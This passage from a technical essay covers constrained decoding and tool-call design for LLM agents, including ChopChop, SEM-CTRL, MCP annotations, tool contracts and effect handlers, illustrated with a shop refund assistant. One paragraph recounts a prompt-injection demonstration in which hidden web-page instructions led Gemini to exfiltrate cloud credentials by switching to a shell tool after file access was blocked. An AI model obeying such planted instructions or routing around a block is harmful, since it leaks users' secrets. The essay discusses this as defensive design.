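The prefix automaton took 11,249 lines of Python and enforces only TypeScript's types. ChopChop is a framework for enforcing other properties without writing a new engine for each one. The developer supplies a grammar and one or more pruners. The grammar also defines how to turn text into a syntax tree, which records a program's structure. A pruner is a function that takes a set of trees and returns those with the required property, or an approximation of that set.

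Nagy and colleagues use the example of a model that has to write a sum of odd numbers with an even total. Suppose it has written `1+2`. ChopChop then works in four steps:

1. It splits the prefix into symbols. The last number may already be complete, or it may continue, as in `1+21`.
2. It builds the set of all programs that begin this way: `1+2` itself, 1 plus a longer number starting with 2, and any of these with further numbers added.
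3. It applies the pruners. The first removes every sum that contains an even number, including `1+2`. The second removes every sum with an odd total.
4. It checks whether anything is left. The sum `1+21` is, since both numbers are odd and the total is 22, so the prefix passes.

If the model now proposes a plus sign, the prefix becomes `1+2+`. The 2 can no longer be extended to an odd number, so the pruners remove everything and the decoder rejects the token.

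The fourth step checks whether a set of programs contains one with the required property, a question called realizability. The set is usually infinite, so ChopChop stores it as a finite description that refers to itself, such as "a sum is either a number or a sum plus a number". Coinduction is a way of defining and computing with such infinite objects. When a pruner returns to a part of the description it has already started on, ChopChop links to the earlier result instead of expanding the part again, so the pruned set is also a finite description that refers to itself.

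The emptiness check also has to handle the loop, because a sum plus a number exists only if a sum exists. ChopChop first assumes the set is empty, then recomputes the answer from the parts until it stops changing. In the example, `1+21` changes the answer to "not empty" on the first pass.

Nagy and colleagues tried two applications. In the first, the model had to rewrite a small program as an equivalent one, for example by naming a repeated subexpression. The pruner for this task uses an e-graph, a data structure that compactly stores all programs reachable from the original through given rewrite rules, such as swapping the two sides of an addition. In the second, the model had to write well-typed programs in a subset of TypeScript. The table shows the percentage of successful runs on 10 equivalence tasks and 72 TypeScript tasks, over five sampling temperatures.

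| Task and model | No constraint | Grammar only | ChopChop | Mündler and colleagues' engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 0 | 2 | 90 | – |
| Equivalence, CodeLlama 7B | 26 | 46 | 82 | – |
| Equivalence, CodeLlama 13B | 26 | 30 | 76 | – |
| TypeScript, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 59 | 35 | 76 | 94 |
| TypeScript, CodeLlama 7B | 86 | 80 | 94 | 98 |
| TypeScript, CodeLlama 13B | 72 | 66 | 89 | 96 |

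The equivalence figures are for a prompt that told the models to mark off their code from any commentary. When the prompt omitted that instruction, no run succeeded without ChopChop. With only a grammar constraint, a model could write an English sentence that parsed as a series of function calls.

The success criteria are weaker than they may seem. A TypeScript program counted as successful if it compiled, even if it did not do the task, and a model could have satisfied the equivalence constraint by returning the original program unchanged. The models tested are also small and old.

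ChopChop's type pruner makes the opposite kind of error from the prefix automaton. It keeps every well-typed program but lets through some prefixes that can't be completed into one, and a final check catches the resulting invalid programs. No checker for this problem can be both sound and complete. The prefix automaton scored higher, mainly because it supports more of TypeScript and the models often ignored the instruction to stay within ChopChop's subset.

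ChopChop added between 49 and 564 milliseconds per token. CodeLlama 13B needs only about 81 milliseconds per token by itself, so generation with that model took roughly one and a half to three times as long. This slowdown is tolerable for a ten-line program but annoying for a long one, although Nagy and colleagues call the overhead "a very small price".

Some properties, such as the rule that data must never flow in a circle, are easier to state over graphs than over trees. *Projectional Decoding* (Chen, Hernández López and Babikian, 2026) proposes keeping a partial graph of the program during generation, which marks each element as certain, possible, absent or in error. In a small preliminary test with three Qwen3 models, between 73 and 80 per cent of programs met all semantic constraints, compared with 49 to 61 per cent with a grammar alone. The rest probably failed because the decoder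 couldn't backtrack from dead ends.

### SEM-CTRL

A valid program may still fail to solve its task. Albinhassan and colleagues distinguish validity (following the rules) from correctness (solving the task), and SEM-CTRL uses a different mechanism for each.

It uses answer set grammars for validity. These attach logical conditions to the rules of a context-free grammar and can add background facts. For example, a grammar can require equal numbers of a's, b's and c's. Each rule that produces a letter adds one to that letter's count, and the top rule rejects any tree whose three counts are not all equal. During generation, the engine keeps every partial tree that fits the prefix. It permits a token only if a logic solver finds that at least one of these trees can be extended with that token without breaking a condition.

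For correctness, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many continuations and explores those that score well more heavily. A valid sequence that reaches the goal scores 1, and any other sequence gets a penalty that grows with its distance from the goal. In the tests, only 1 to 15 tokens were valid at any step, which kept the search manageable.

The main test was Blocksworld, a planning puzzle in which the model must restack blocks by legal moves. Legal moves alone don't guarantee a solution, since the model could pick up and put down the same block forever. On 600 problems, SEM-CTRL raised the share solved from 0 to 74 per cent for the one-billion-parameter Llama and from 23 to 97 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter one. OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model o4-mini solved 98.5 per cent without SEM-CTRL.

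On a subset of 50 problems, the small Llama solved 6 per cent with the constraints alone, 12 per cent with the search alone and 76 per cent with both. Restricting the model to legal moves therefore helped little without a search for the goal.

The comparison with reasoning models isn't quite even, because SEM-CTRL had a formal version of the rules and a function that measured the distance to the goal. Albinhassan and colleagues consider SEM-CTRL more efficient because it generated far fewer tokens, but checking the constraints added an average of 36 seconds per Blocksworld problem to the larger Llama's running time.

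Blocksworld also suits the method because its entire state fits into the grammar's background facts, so the search can try moves without consequences. A refund assistant would need a simulation of the shop and a formula for how far a refund is from the right one, and a developer who could write that formula would have little need for the model.

### When a constraint rejects valid programs

Soundness, which means excluding every invalid program, seems essential because an invalid program may do damage, but a decoder also needs to accept enough valid programs. A rejected valid program can usually be written another way, yet Cesario (2026) found that overly restrictive decoders can badly impair a model's ability to follow the user's intent and write code that works. *Language Models Need Some Space*, the student research abstract at the programming-language conference PLDI that reports this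 finding, still holds that decoders should exclude invalid programs entirely.

*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) reports that complete constraints improved functional correctness, but incomplete ones reduced it by up to 97 per cent. The most harmful restriction was a ban on the optional space before an equals sign, while a ban on comments did no harm relative to the complete constraint. The space doesn't change what the code means, but a model that has learned to write it would run into the ban at nearly every assignment. The model can easily do without comments.

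The effect of a constraint therefore seems to depend more on how often the model would have used the forbidden forms than on how much of the language is missing. This would also explain why type-constrained generation improved results even though its checker is incomplete, since the types it rejects are rare in ordinary code. In the opposite case, shown in the grammar-only column of the table, Nagy and colleagues restricted the models to a small part of TypeScript, and fewer programs compiled than with no constraint.

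Cesario attributes the damage to a mismatch between the language as the model represents it and the language that the constraint permits, and proposes reducing variability by preprocessing the training data, designing languages with fewer ways to write the same thing, or changing the neural architecture. A developer who uses an existing model and an existing language can't do any of these, but can write the grammar to fit the model's usual output. In the refund schema, for example, the fixed spacing should match what the model normally writes.

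Another approach is to let the model generate without constraints, validate the finished output and return any errors to the model. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* tested this on 9,558 real-world JSON schemas, many of which contain conditions that no context-free grammar can express. Popular constrained decoders handled as few as 50 per cent of the schemas. Validation with error feedback handled 95 per cent, usually adding one to three seconds per schema. Models have seen a lot of JSON in training, so the method may do worse on unfamiliar formats.

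For tool calls, this approach is no less safe, because nothing happens until the execution layer runs the finished call. It also works with commercial models whose interfaces return only the chosen tokens and so don't allow custom constraints during generation. Such constraints are most useful when retries take a lot of compute or when the model rarely gets the form right unaided, as with DeepSeek-Coder on the equivalence tasks.

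### A well-typed refund of the wrong order

Suppose the refund assistant writes a short program for the customer with the broken lamp:

`const order = get_order("4471"); issue_refund(order.id, order.price);`

A type checker can establish that the variable `order` exists, that `issue_refund` receives an order number and an amount of money in the right positions, and that the amount comes from an order record. More elaborate type systems also track which resources a program may use. This program passes all of these checks, and the refund doesn't exceed the order's price. But the customer's order is 4417, and the program refunds a different one. The checks miss this error because both order numbers have the same type.

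An equivalence constraint also can't ensure that the order number is correct. It could guarantee that the program does exactly what a reference refund program does, but the reference program would take the order number as an input.

The scaffold could look up the customer's order numbers before generation and permit only those, either in the grammar or as background facts in an answer set grammar. That would exclude 4471 if the login identifies the right customer. It wouldn't help if the customer had bought two lamps in separate orders and the model chose the wrong one. The list can also go out of date between generation and execution, for instance if an employee refunds order 4417 by hand. The execution layer must therefore still check ownership and earlier refunds against the live database immediately before the call runs.

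## Connecting the model to tools through calls, code and scaffolds

The execution layer can check a refund against the shop's database only if it receives the request in a form it can inspect. A scaffold can let the model request one operation at a time, have it write a program that performs several, or use it only to fill gaps in a program that a developer wrote. This choice determines who decides the order of the effects and how much of a run the execution layer can check before any of them occur.

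### One call to get_order

The scaffold stores a definition of each tool. The one for get_order might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "get_order",
  "description": "Look up the items, price and status of an order",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {"order": {"type": "string"}},
    "required": ["order"]
  }
}
```

When the customer writes about the broken lamp, the call takes five steps:

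1. The scaffold sends the model the definition together with the customer's message. The model knows nothing else about the tool, so the description does the job of documentation.
2. The model writes a request for get_order with the arguments `{"order": "4417"}`, in whatever syntax its developers trained it to use.
3. A parser turns this text into a JSON object with an ID, a function name and arguments. In the thermostat agent by Educated Guesswork, this is the job of Ollama, a program for running models locally, because each family of models marks up its messages differently.
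4. The execution layer looks up the function by name, checks the arguments against the definition and queries the database.
5. The scaffold appends the call and its result (one lamp, 40 euros, delivered) to the conversation under the same ID, and sends the whole conversation to the model again. The model is stateless, so without the record of the call it couldn't tell what the result refers to.

The model then writes another call or a reply to the customer. A reply without a call ends the loop.

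A model may also put several calls into one response. The thermostat program takes the first call and drops the others without reporting an error. If the refund assistant worked this way and the model requested the refund and the ledger entry together, the shop would pay 40 euros and might never record it.

### Calls, programs and fixed scripts

With structured calls, the model decides the order of effects one step at a time. The scaffold can inspect each call with its actual arguments before running it, but it can't inspect the calls that will follow. The advantage is that the model can react to each result. For instance, it can skip the confirmation email if the refund fails, unless it wrote both calls in the same response.

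This design uses many tokens because every request repeats the conversation. If the instructions, tool definitions and customer's message take $P$ tokens and each call with its result adds $d$, a run with $n$ calls sends the model

$$(n+1)P + \frac{n(n+1)}{2}d$$

tokens in total. With $P = 2{,}000$ and $d = 150$, the four calls of a good refund run come to 11,500 tokens. Providers can reduce the cost by caching the part of the prompt that stays the same.

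With model-written code, the model composes the tools in a program:

```javascript
const order = get_order("4417");
if (order.status === "delivered") {
  issue_refund(order.id, order.price);
  edit_ledger(order.id, order.price);
  send_email(order.id, "We have refunded your lamp.");
}
```

The model still decides the order, but before it has any results. It needs only two requests, one to write the program and one to reply to the customer, which total roughly 4,200 tokens with the same invented numbers. The saving is larger when the tools return a lot of data, because the program can process it outside the model's context. Anthropic applied this to web search in February 2026. Willison's *75 posts tagged “llm-tool-use”* quotes an entry in which the company claims that letting Claude write code to filter search results improves both accuracy and token efficiency.

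A checker can inspect the whole program before it runs and confirm, for example, that no refund precedes the lookup, but it can't confirm that the amount is 40 because `order.price` has no value yet. If the scaffold also intercepts each tool call as the program makes it, it can check such values too. This technique is related to what programming-language researchers call effect handlers. The program itself also needs restrictions, and one approach uses the type system of the language Scala to impose them.

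The two designs overlap, because a structured call can have a program as its argument. A tool that runs shell commands or database queries takes a string, and a schema that requires only a string permits any command. Willison reports that in November 2025 the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated the consequences on Google's programming tool Antigravity. Instructions hidden in a web page told the model, Gemini, to collect cloud credentials from a file. Antigravity's file-reading tools blocked access to that file, so the model used the general command tool to print its contents. A restriction on one tool therefore protects a file only if no other tool can access it.

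With a fixed program, the developer decides the sequence of steps. The program looks up the order, asks the model whether the message reports a broken item, a late delivery or something else, makes the refund if the rules allow it, and asks the model to write the email. The developer can test every path before the shop installs the program, and the model's output cannot add a fifth operation. Requests to the model are short because they need no tool definitions. However, the program is less flexible, so a customer who wants a replacement lamp falls under "something else" and has to wait for an employee.

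A mixture suits the refund assistant best. The shop knows in advance that the refund should come before the ledger entry and the email, so a developer can put these steps into a single tool, `refund_order`, and let the model decide whether to call it. This is much harder for a coding agent, because nobody can list the useful sequences of edits and commands beforehand.

### Languages for prompting

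Several projects from the early 2020s made it easier to write fixed programs around a model. LMQL, from ETH Zurich, is a query language that mixes Python with prompts. The programmer writes text with gaps and sets conditions on what may fill them, such as a list of permitted words. The decoder enforces these conditions where it can. Guidance, a Python library that began at Microsoft, works similarly. The program inserts the fixed text itself, so the model generates only the text that fills the gaps.

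SGLang added operations for splitting a prompt into parallel branches and joining the results, and a server that reuses computation when prompts start with the same text. DSPy, from Stanford, relies less on hand-written prompts. The programmer declares a step's inputs and outputs, such as a complaint and its category, and an optimizer searches for instructions and examples that score well on a given measure.

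Some of this work is now part of the software that agents run on. Li and colleagues have built XGrammar-2 into SGLang, which they describe as a serving framework (software that runs models for many users), and into its rival vLLM. The decoding engine llguidance originated in Guidance.

All four projects treat prompting as programming, but they mainly control text: which prompts the model receives, in what order, and what form the answers take. If a programmer calls edit_ledger from such a program, it runs as an ordinary Python function, and what happens when it fails halfway depends on how that function is written.

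### Schema modes

A scaffold that uses a commercial model sends the tool definitions to the provider. The provider can show the schema in each definition to the model as text, and the model usually follows it. The provider can also enforce the schema by constrained decoding. OpenAI has offered enforcement since August 2024 and Anthropic since November 2025.

Enforcing a tool's schema during decoding matters even for strong models. In July 2026 Willison quoted a report by the programmer Armin Ronacher that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented fields when calling the edit tool of Pi, a coding agent, while older Claude models did not. The edits were usually right, but Pi rejected the calls because they didn't match the schema and prompted the model to retry. Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trained the newer models heavily on the edit tool of its own product, Claude Code. Whatever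 the cause, decoding that enforced Pi's schema would have made the extra fields impossible.

Pi could have ignored the extra fields and saved a retry, but rejecting the call is safer for tools with serious effects. If the model adds the field `"currency": "SEK"` to a refund of 40, a tool that ignores the field refunds 40 euros instead of 40 Swedish kronor, which is about ten times as much.

### The Model Context Protocol

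The Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, is an open standard for connecting scaffolds to tools. A server offers the tools, and a client in the scaffold calls them. The shop could offer its four tools on one server and use them from any scaffold that supports MCP. The protocol's main software libraries had close to half a billion downloads a month when its maintainers released the current version on July 28.

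The client sends a `tools/list` request to get the tool definitions and a `tools/call` request to run a tool. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires the server to validate all inputs. If the server declares a schema for its results, they must follow it. None of this constrains the model's decoding, which the client and the model's provider control. Servers may now use every keyword of the current JSON Schema standard, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), including some that constrained decoders can't enforce.

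A tool call can produce two kinds of error. A protocol error means the request itself was wrong, for example because it named an unknown tool. A tool execution error means the tool could not do what the call asked, for example because a date was in the past. The client should pass execution errors to the model, which can often correct the arguments and try again.

The July version of the Model Context Protocol made it stateless, so a server can no longer rely on a session to connect one call with the next. If a task needs several calls, such as filling a shopping basket, the first call returns an identifier called a handle, and the model includes it in later calls. The protocol's guidance calls a handle "a name, not a capability", meaning that having a handle does not in itself give permission to use it. A server that identifies its users should therefore check on every call whether the user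 is allowed to use the handle.

A tool can also ask for confirmation in the middle of a call. The server returns a question instead of a result, and the client sends the call again with the answer attached. Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase, quoted in the release announcement, plans to use this before queries that delete data. The safeguard works only if the client puts the question to a person. The command-line version of Datasette Agent, a database assistant that Willison develops, has an option that answers yes to every confirmation question. An MCP client could do the same, and the server could not detect it.

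### Read-only and destructive hints

A server can attach four annotations to a tool. They indicate whether it only reads (`readOnlyHint`), whether its changes are destructive rather than additive (`destructiveHint`), whether repeating a call with the same arguments is safe (`idempotentHint`), and whether it reaches outside parties (`openWorldHint`). According to a March blog post by the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026), a client should by default treat a tool without annotations as one that makes destructive changes, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside parties.

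For the refund assistant, honest annotations would look like this:

| Tool | Read-only | Destructive | Idempotent | Open world | Class of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| get_order | Yes | – | – | No | Read-only |
| edit_ledger | No | Yes, it replaces a value | Yes, if it sets the value | No | Reversible |
| issue_refund | No | No, it adds a payment | No | Yes | Compensable |
| send_email | No | No, it adds a message | No | Yes | Irreversible |

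The destructive hint does not reliably indicate which calls the shop can reverse. A client that asks for confirmation only before destructive calls would ask before the ledger edit, which is reversible, but would send the email without asking. The refund and the email have identical annotations although they belong to different classes. A developer who wants to treat irreversible calls differently therefore needs to define a separate label. MCP permits this as custom metadata, but other developers' clients will not recognize it.

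The Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to treat tool annotations as untrusted unless they come from a server the client trusts. The reference page for its C# library, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, adds that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers. A malicious server can label a tool read-only and then use it to delete files. When the maintainers first discussed annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's inventors, asked what use a client could make of a flag it can't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the display title. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it.

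The Model Context Protocol maintainers say that most clients treat installing a server as a sign of trust and make no further distinction. They recommend using hints for purposes such as confirmation prompts and relying on deterministic mechanisms, such as sandboxes and network controls, for guarantees. That seems right even for a company's own server. The shop can reasonably skip confirmation for get_order because its own developers labelled the tool, but its trusted base then includes those developers and any tests that compare the label with the tool's behaviour.

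Annotations also describe one tool at a time, while some dangers come from combinations. Willison's "lethal trifecta" consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. The refund assistant has all three, since get_order gives it access to private data, the customers' messages are untrusted content and send_email can send data out.

### What MCP leaves open

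The following table covers the July 2026 rules for tools and for sending calls over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use.

| Point | What MCP defines | What it leaves to developers |
|---|---|---|
| Argument types | A JSON Schema for each tool, and a duty of the server to validate inputs | Whether the decoder enforces the schema |
| Order | No general rule; a call that needs a handle must follow the one that creates it | The order of all other calls |
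| Concurrency | A separate HTTP request for each call | Whether calls may overlap, and what happens if they change the same data |
| Retries | A new request with a new ID if the response stream breaks | How the server recognizes a repeated call |
| Partial failure | An error flag and a message | Which changes the tool made before it failed |
| Atomicity (all of a group of changes happen, or none) | No rule; optional guidance mentions handles for database transactions | Whether several calls succeed or fail together |
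| Declared effects | Four optional hints | Whether the hints are true, and which data the tool touches |

The rule on retries can lead the shop to pay a refund twice. A server may answer a call with a stream of messages that ends in the result. If the client closes the stream, the server must treat the call as cancelled, but Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) says only that it should stop work "as soon as practical". Suppose the connection breaks just after issue_refund has paid 20 euros for a scratched lampshade. The client never gets the result and sends the call again under a new ID, so the server can't tell from the ID that it is a repeat. The customer then receives 40 euros in total. The rule that refunds must not exceed the price doesn't prevent this, because the lamp cost 40 euros. To prevent it, the shop has to add to the tool an identifier that stays the same across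 attempts.

It is just as easy to leave the effects of partial failure unclear. When Datasette Agent asks a user to approve several database changes, its dialog explains that they run in order and that later ones will not run if one fails, but not whether the earlier changes stay in place. If a refund succeeds and the ledger entry after it fails, keeping the earlier change would leave a payment without a record, while undoing it would leave no payment.

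### Two edits to one ledger row

Parallel calls are common because they save time. Moonshot claims that its model Kimi K2.5 can direct up to 100 sub-agents in parallel across as many as 1,500 tool calls, and that this cuts execution time by up to a factor of 4.5.

Suppose the shop's ledger has a row for the month's total refunds, which stands at 100 euros. The assistant has just refunded 40 euros to one customer and 25 to another, and the scaffold runs both calls to edit_ledger at the same time. Each call reads the total, adds its amount and writes the sum back.

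| Step | First call (add 40) | Second call (add 25) | Total in the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 100 | | 100 |
| 2 | | Reads 100 | 100 |
| 3 | Writes 140 | | 140 |
| 4 | | Writes 125 | 125 |

The total should be 165. Both calls report success and every argument is correct, so you can't tell from a schema or the trace that 40 euros are missing. Database programmers call this a lost update. Undoing the first call would make it worse, because both calls saved 100 as the old value. The row would go back to 100, which would erase the second refund as well.

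Running the calls one after the other fixes this version of the tool. It doesn't help if edit_ledger takes the new total as its argument. The model may have read 100 once and then written two calls, one setting the row to 140 and the other to 125, in which case the second call still overwrites the first.

A safer edit_ledger takes the expected old value as well as the new one, and the database compares and writes in a single step. The second call, "change 100 to 125", then fails because the row already contains 140, and the model can read the row again and write 165. The replace command in Claude's text editor, whose design Willison recommends, similarly requires the exact old text, so an edit fails if the passage has since changed. The comparison has to happen in the tool or the database, because a scaffold that queues its own calls can't stop an employee from editing the same row by hand.

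## Writing a specification for tools and the runtime

The shop has to decide what MCP does not specify. A specification of the execution layer defines the states the shop's data can be in, the state transition each call causes, what happens when a call fails, and the effects each tool may have.

### The steps of a run

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe a run as a series of configurations. A configuration is a snapshot of the system between two steps:

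$$(\mathcal{S}, L_{in}, L_{out}, T_{in}, T_{out})$$

$L_{in}$ is the text that the model will read next, $L_{out}$ the text it has just written, $T_{in}$ the pending tool call and $T_{out}$ the tool's result. $\mathcal{S}$ contains the model, the scaffold's parser and the tools. It also contains the tool state $T_S$, which assigns a value to every variable that the tools use. Five rules turn one configuration into the next:

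- **Infer:** the model reads $L_{in}$ and writes $L_{out}$.
- **Invoke:** the parser finds a tool call in $L_{out}$, moves it to $T_{in}$ and appends a record of it to $L_{in}$.
- **Execute:** the tool runs, puts its result in $T_{out}$ and may change the tool state.
- **Feedback:** the scaffold appends the result to $L_{in}$.
- **Terminate:** if $L_{out}$ contains no call, it becomes the final reply. The rule empties $L_{in}$, so no further rule applies.

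In slightly simplified notation, the Execute rule is

$$\frac{T_R(T_{in}, T_S) = (T_{out}, T_S')}{(\mathcal{S}[T_S], L_{in}, \epsilon, T_{in}, \epsilon) \to (\mathcal{S}[T_S'], L_{in}, \epsilon, (), T_{out})}$$

If the statement above the line is true, the system can take the step below it. $T_R$ is the function that runs tools, $\epsilon$ is an empty text, and $()$ means no call is pending.

The table applies the rules to the refund for the broken lamp, starting after get_order has returned. It leaves out the ledger entry and the email, and $h$ stands for the conversation so far.

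| Rule | Model input | Model output | Pending call | Result | Refunded on 4417 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $h$ | – | – | – | 0 |
| Infer | $h$ | Text with a refund call | – | – | 0 |
| Invoke | $h$, call | – | Refund 40 on 4417 | – | 0 |
| Execute | $h$, call | – | – | "paid" | 40 |
| Feedback | $h$, call, "paid" | – | – | – | 40 |
| Infer | $h$, call, "paid" | Reply to the customer | – | – | 40 |
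| Terminate | – | Reply to the customer | – | – | 40 |

Only Execute changes the last column. This also holds in Agent-C, which Kamath and colleagues built on these rules to enforce policies on sequences of tool calls. Agent-C adds the trace to the configuration and replaces the plain model call in Infer with a procedure that checks each proposed tool call. The procedure can read the tool state through functions that the tools' developers supply, such as one that compares a payment method with the one on the order.

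The shop can't adopt these rules unchanged because they assume that every tool returns a result, so they don't cover a lost connection. If a call would produce the result $y$ and the new state $T_S'$, the shop's version of Execute needs three possible outcomes: the new state with $y$, the new state with "timeout", and the old state with "timeout". The scaffold receives the same message in the last two cases, but the customer has the money only if the state changed.

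The rules also allow only one pending call, and only the agent changes the tool state, so the lost ledger update can't happen. It can happen in the shop because Agent-C reads the tool state during Infer, but the tool runs two steps later, and the state may have changed by then.

Small gaps in a rule can also cause bugs. As printed, Terminate requires only that the model's output is not empty, so it could apply to an output that contains a refund call. The accompanying text excludes this, but a programmer who worked from the formula alone could build a scaffold that sometimes ends the run without issuing the refund.

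### Contracts for the refund and the ledger edit

A contract specifies what a tool does, which the rules don't. It consists of a precondition, which must hold before the tool runs, and a postcondition, which must hold afterwards. The usual notation, $\{P\}\;t\;\{Q\}$, comes from the logic that Tony Hoare published in 1969 for proving programs correct. A frame condition also states what the tool must leave unchanged.

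In the contracts below, $c$ is the logged-in customer, $card(o)$ is the card that paid for order $o$, and a prime marks a value after the call. The scaffold creates the identifier $k$ once for each refund and reuses it for any retry.

| Part | issue_refund(o, a, k) | edit_ledger(r, old, new, k) |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | $owner(o) = c$; the order has arrived; $a > 0$; $refunded(o) + a \le price(o)$; no earlier refund has the identifier $k$ | $r$ is a row for refund totals; refund $k$ has gone through but is not in the ledger; $new - old$ is the amount of refund $k$ |
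| Postcondition | $refunded'(o) = refunded(o) + a$; $card(o)$ receives $a$; the payment record contains $k$ | $ledger'(r) = new$; the ledger lists $k$; the undo file contains $r$ and $old$ |
| Frame condition | Only $refunded(o)$, the payment record for $k$ and the balance on $card(o)$ may change | Only row $r$, the ledger's list of refunds and the undo file may change |
| Failed precondition | Nothing changes. If $k$ has already appeared, the tool returns the first result again | Nothing changes |
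| Other errors | Payment service declines: nothing changes | Row $r$ no longer contains $old$: nothing changes, and the model reads the row again |
| Timeout | Either nothing has changed or the full postcondition holds; the scaffold retries with the same $k$ | Either nothing has changed or the full postcondition holds; the scaffold checks whether the ledger lists $k$ |

The tool has to look up $k$ before it checks the total. Suppose the connection breaks after the shop has paid the 40 euros, and the scaffold retries. If the tool checked the total first, it would reject the retry because 40 plus 40 exceeds the price, and the model might tell the customer that no refund is possible. The ledger contract also requires the refund call to come before the ledger call, since the ledger can't record a refund that has not gone through.

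Without the frame condition, a version of issue_refund that also cancelled the customer's other orders would satisfy the contract. Nobody can list everything that should stay the same, so the condition specifies the set $M$ of things that may change and requires that $s'(x) = s(x)$ for every $x$ outside $M$. In a shared database, the condition has to apply only to what the call itself writes, because comparing the whole database before and after the call would attribute to the refund a purchase that another customer made during the call.

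A contract for a whole tool works poorly if the tool runs shell commands, since its effects depend on the command. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) instead uses a catalog that describes each call by attributes including the tool, the type of access, the resource and the class of side effect. Reading a source file and pushing code to a server then get different descriptions even if both go through the same shell. The system's guarantees depend on the catalog describing every call correctly, which is hard for arbitrary shell commands.

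*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) distinguishes three levels of assurance for constraints. The program gives a prompt-only constraint to the model but never verifies it. The program tests a code-checked constraint. A capability-bound constraint can't fail, because the component lacks the means to break it. The limit on the refund total is code-checked. The frame condition becomes capability-bound if the tool uses a database account that can write only to the listed tables. The condition that the lamp was broken remains prompt-only unless an employee looks at a photograph.

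A shop that buys its payment tool can still add a precondition to it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) defines a restricted tool $T|_{Pre}$ that takes the same inputs and runs the same code as $T$, but runs only in states where $Pre$ holds. The paper applies this to a tool that settles an agreement between agents. The original tool could settle at any time, but the restricted one can settle only after the agreement's goal has been met.

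### Checking contracts at run time

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) checks each tool's preconditions and postconditions while the agent runs. The scaffold keeps a trusted state, a typed record of facts that have passed its checks. It offers the model only tools whose preconditions hold in this state. If a tool's result fails its postcondition, the scaffold discards it and leaves the trusted state unchanged.

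This protects the scaffold's record, but it doesn't undo the tool's effects. If get_order returns an empty answer, discarding it is enough. If issue_refund pays 400 euros instead of 40, the postcondition fails after the money has gone, and leaving the trusted state unchanged would make the record wrong. For tools with side effects, a failed postcondition should stop the run and start a repair.

Liu and colleagues also tested the agent with one or both checks switched off. On three groups of tasks from the benchmark MCP-Universe, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had an average success rate of 57.0 per cent with both checks, 52.5 without preconditions, 46.2 without postconditions and 37.6 without either. Postconditions helped more, but over half of the results they rejected were empty, so the gain is weak evidence that they catch wrong effects. Another reason for caution is that the paper's conclusion describes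 ToolGate as a method for evaluating models, which doesn't match the framework in the rest of the paper.

### A contract that is too weak

Suppose the developer had written a shorter contract for issue_refund:

$$\{owner(o) = c,\; refunded(o) + a \le price(o)\}\;\; issue\_refund(o, a)\;\; \{refunded'(o) = refunded(o) + a\}$$

It looks reasonable, but it admits the following run:

1. A thief logs in with a stolen password and replaces the card in the customer's profile with his own.
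2. He writes that the lamp in order 4417 arrived broken.
3. The model calls issue_refund for 40 euros. The precondition holds, because the account owns the order and the shop has refunded nothing so far.
4. The tool pays 40 euros to the card in the profile. The postcondition holds, because the total has risen from 0 to 40.

Every check passes and the thief has the money. The full contract excludes this run by naming the card that paid for the order.

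Kamath and colleagues formalise a similar policy for a retail agent. Refunds must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the user's account. Their precondition accepts a payment method if it matches the one on the order or if its name contains "gift_card". They call this a faithful translation, but the formula doesn't check whose gift card it is. Unless the tool checks this itself, the contract allows a refund to a stranger's gift card. Mistakes like this are easy to miss because every trace still satisfies the formula.

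### Effect handlers

Testing a contract on the live shop would be expensive. Effect handlers, a technique from programming language research, let a developer run the same agent program without real effects. The program only requests an operation such as issue_refund. The request pauses the program and passes control to a handler, a separate piece of code that can perform the operation, simulate it, log it or refuse it. The value the handler returns becomes the result of the request.

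The Python library effectful applies this to language models. Basis' *LLM Interface* documents its two main parts: a template, which is a function that the model carries out from a written instruction, and a tool, which is an operation that the model can call. This sketch of the refund assistant leaves out the imports, the ledger and the email:

```python
@Tool.define
def get_order(order: str) -> str:
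    """Look up the items, price and status of an order."""
    raise NotHandled

@Tool.define
def issue_refund(order: str, amount: int) -> str:
    """Refund euros to the card that paid for the order."""
    raise NotHandled

@Template.define
def answer(message: str) -> str:
    """Resolve this complaint with the tools: {message}"""
    raise NotHandled

requests = []

def fake_refund(order, amount):
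    requests.append((order, amount))
    return "paid"

live = {get_order: shop.get_order, issue_refund: shop.pay_refund}
test = {get_order: lambda order: "lamp, 40 euros, delivered",
        issue_refund: fake_refund}

with handler(provider), handler(test):
    answer("The lamp in order 4417 arrived broken.")
```

The `provider` is also a handler, which sends the prompts to a real model. Under `test`, the model receives an invented order, and its refund request goes into a list that the developer can inspect. If `live` replaces `test` in the second-last line, the same program pays real money. A third handler could pass the request on only if the precondition holds.

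As a precaution, the tools in the sketch contain no code of their own. If `issue_refund` contained the payment code, a developer who forgot to list it in `test` would pay a refund during a test. A second precaution is to control which tools the model gets, because the library automatically offers a template every tool and template defined in the surrounding code. In Basis' tutorial, a template that needed two helpers for writing stories received twelve, including one that returns the weather. The refund assistant would also receive an administrator's tool defined in the same file.

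Handlers also determine what happens after errors, and a convenient default can break the contract. The library's retry handler catches tool errors and passes them to the model as messages so that the model can try again. In the tutorial, this gets an answer from an unreliable service. With issue_refund, however, a second attempt would be a new call with a new identifier, which brings back the risk of paying a partial refund twice. The live handler should therefore resolve a timeout itself, using the old identifier, before the model receives any result.

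A test checks only the cases that its simulated answers cover. The fake refund always succeeds, so the test never exercises the timeout case. The error rows of the contract list other answers to simulate. Handlers also can't intercept anything that doesn't go through an operation, such as a function that opens its own network connection.

### A typed lambda calculus for agents

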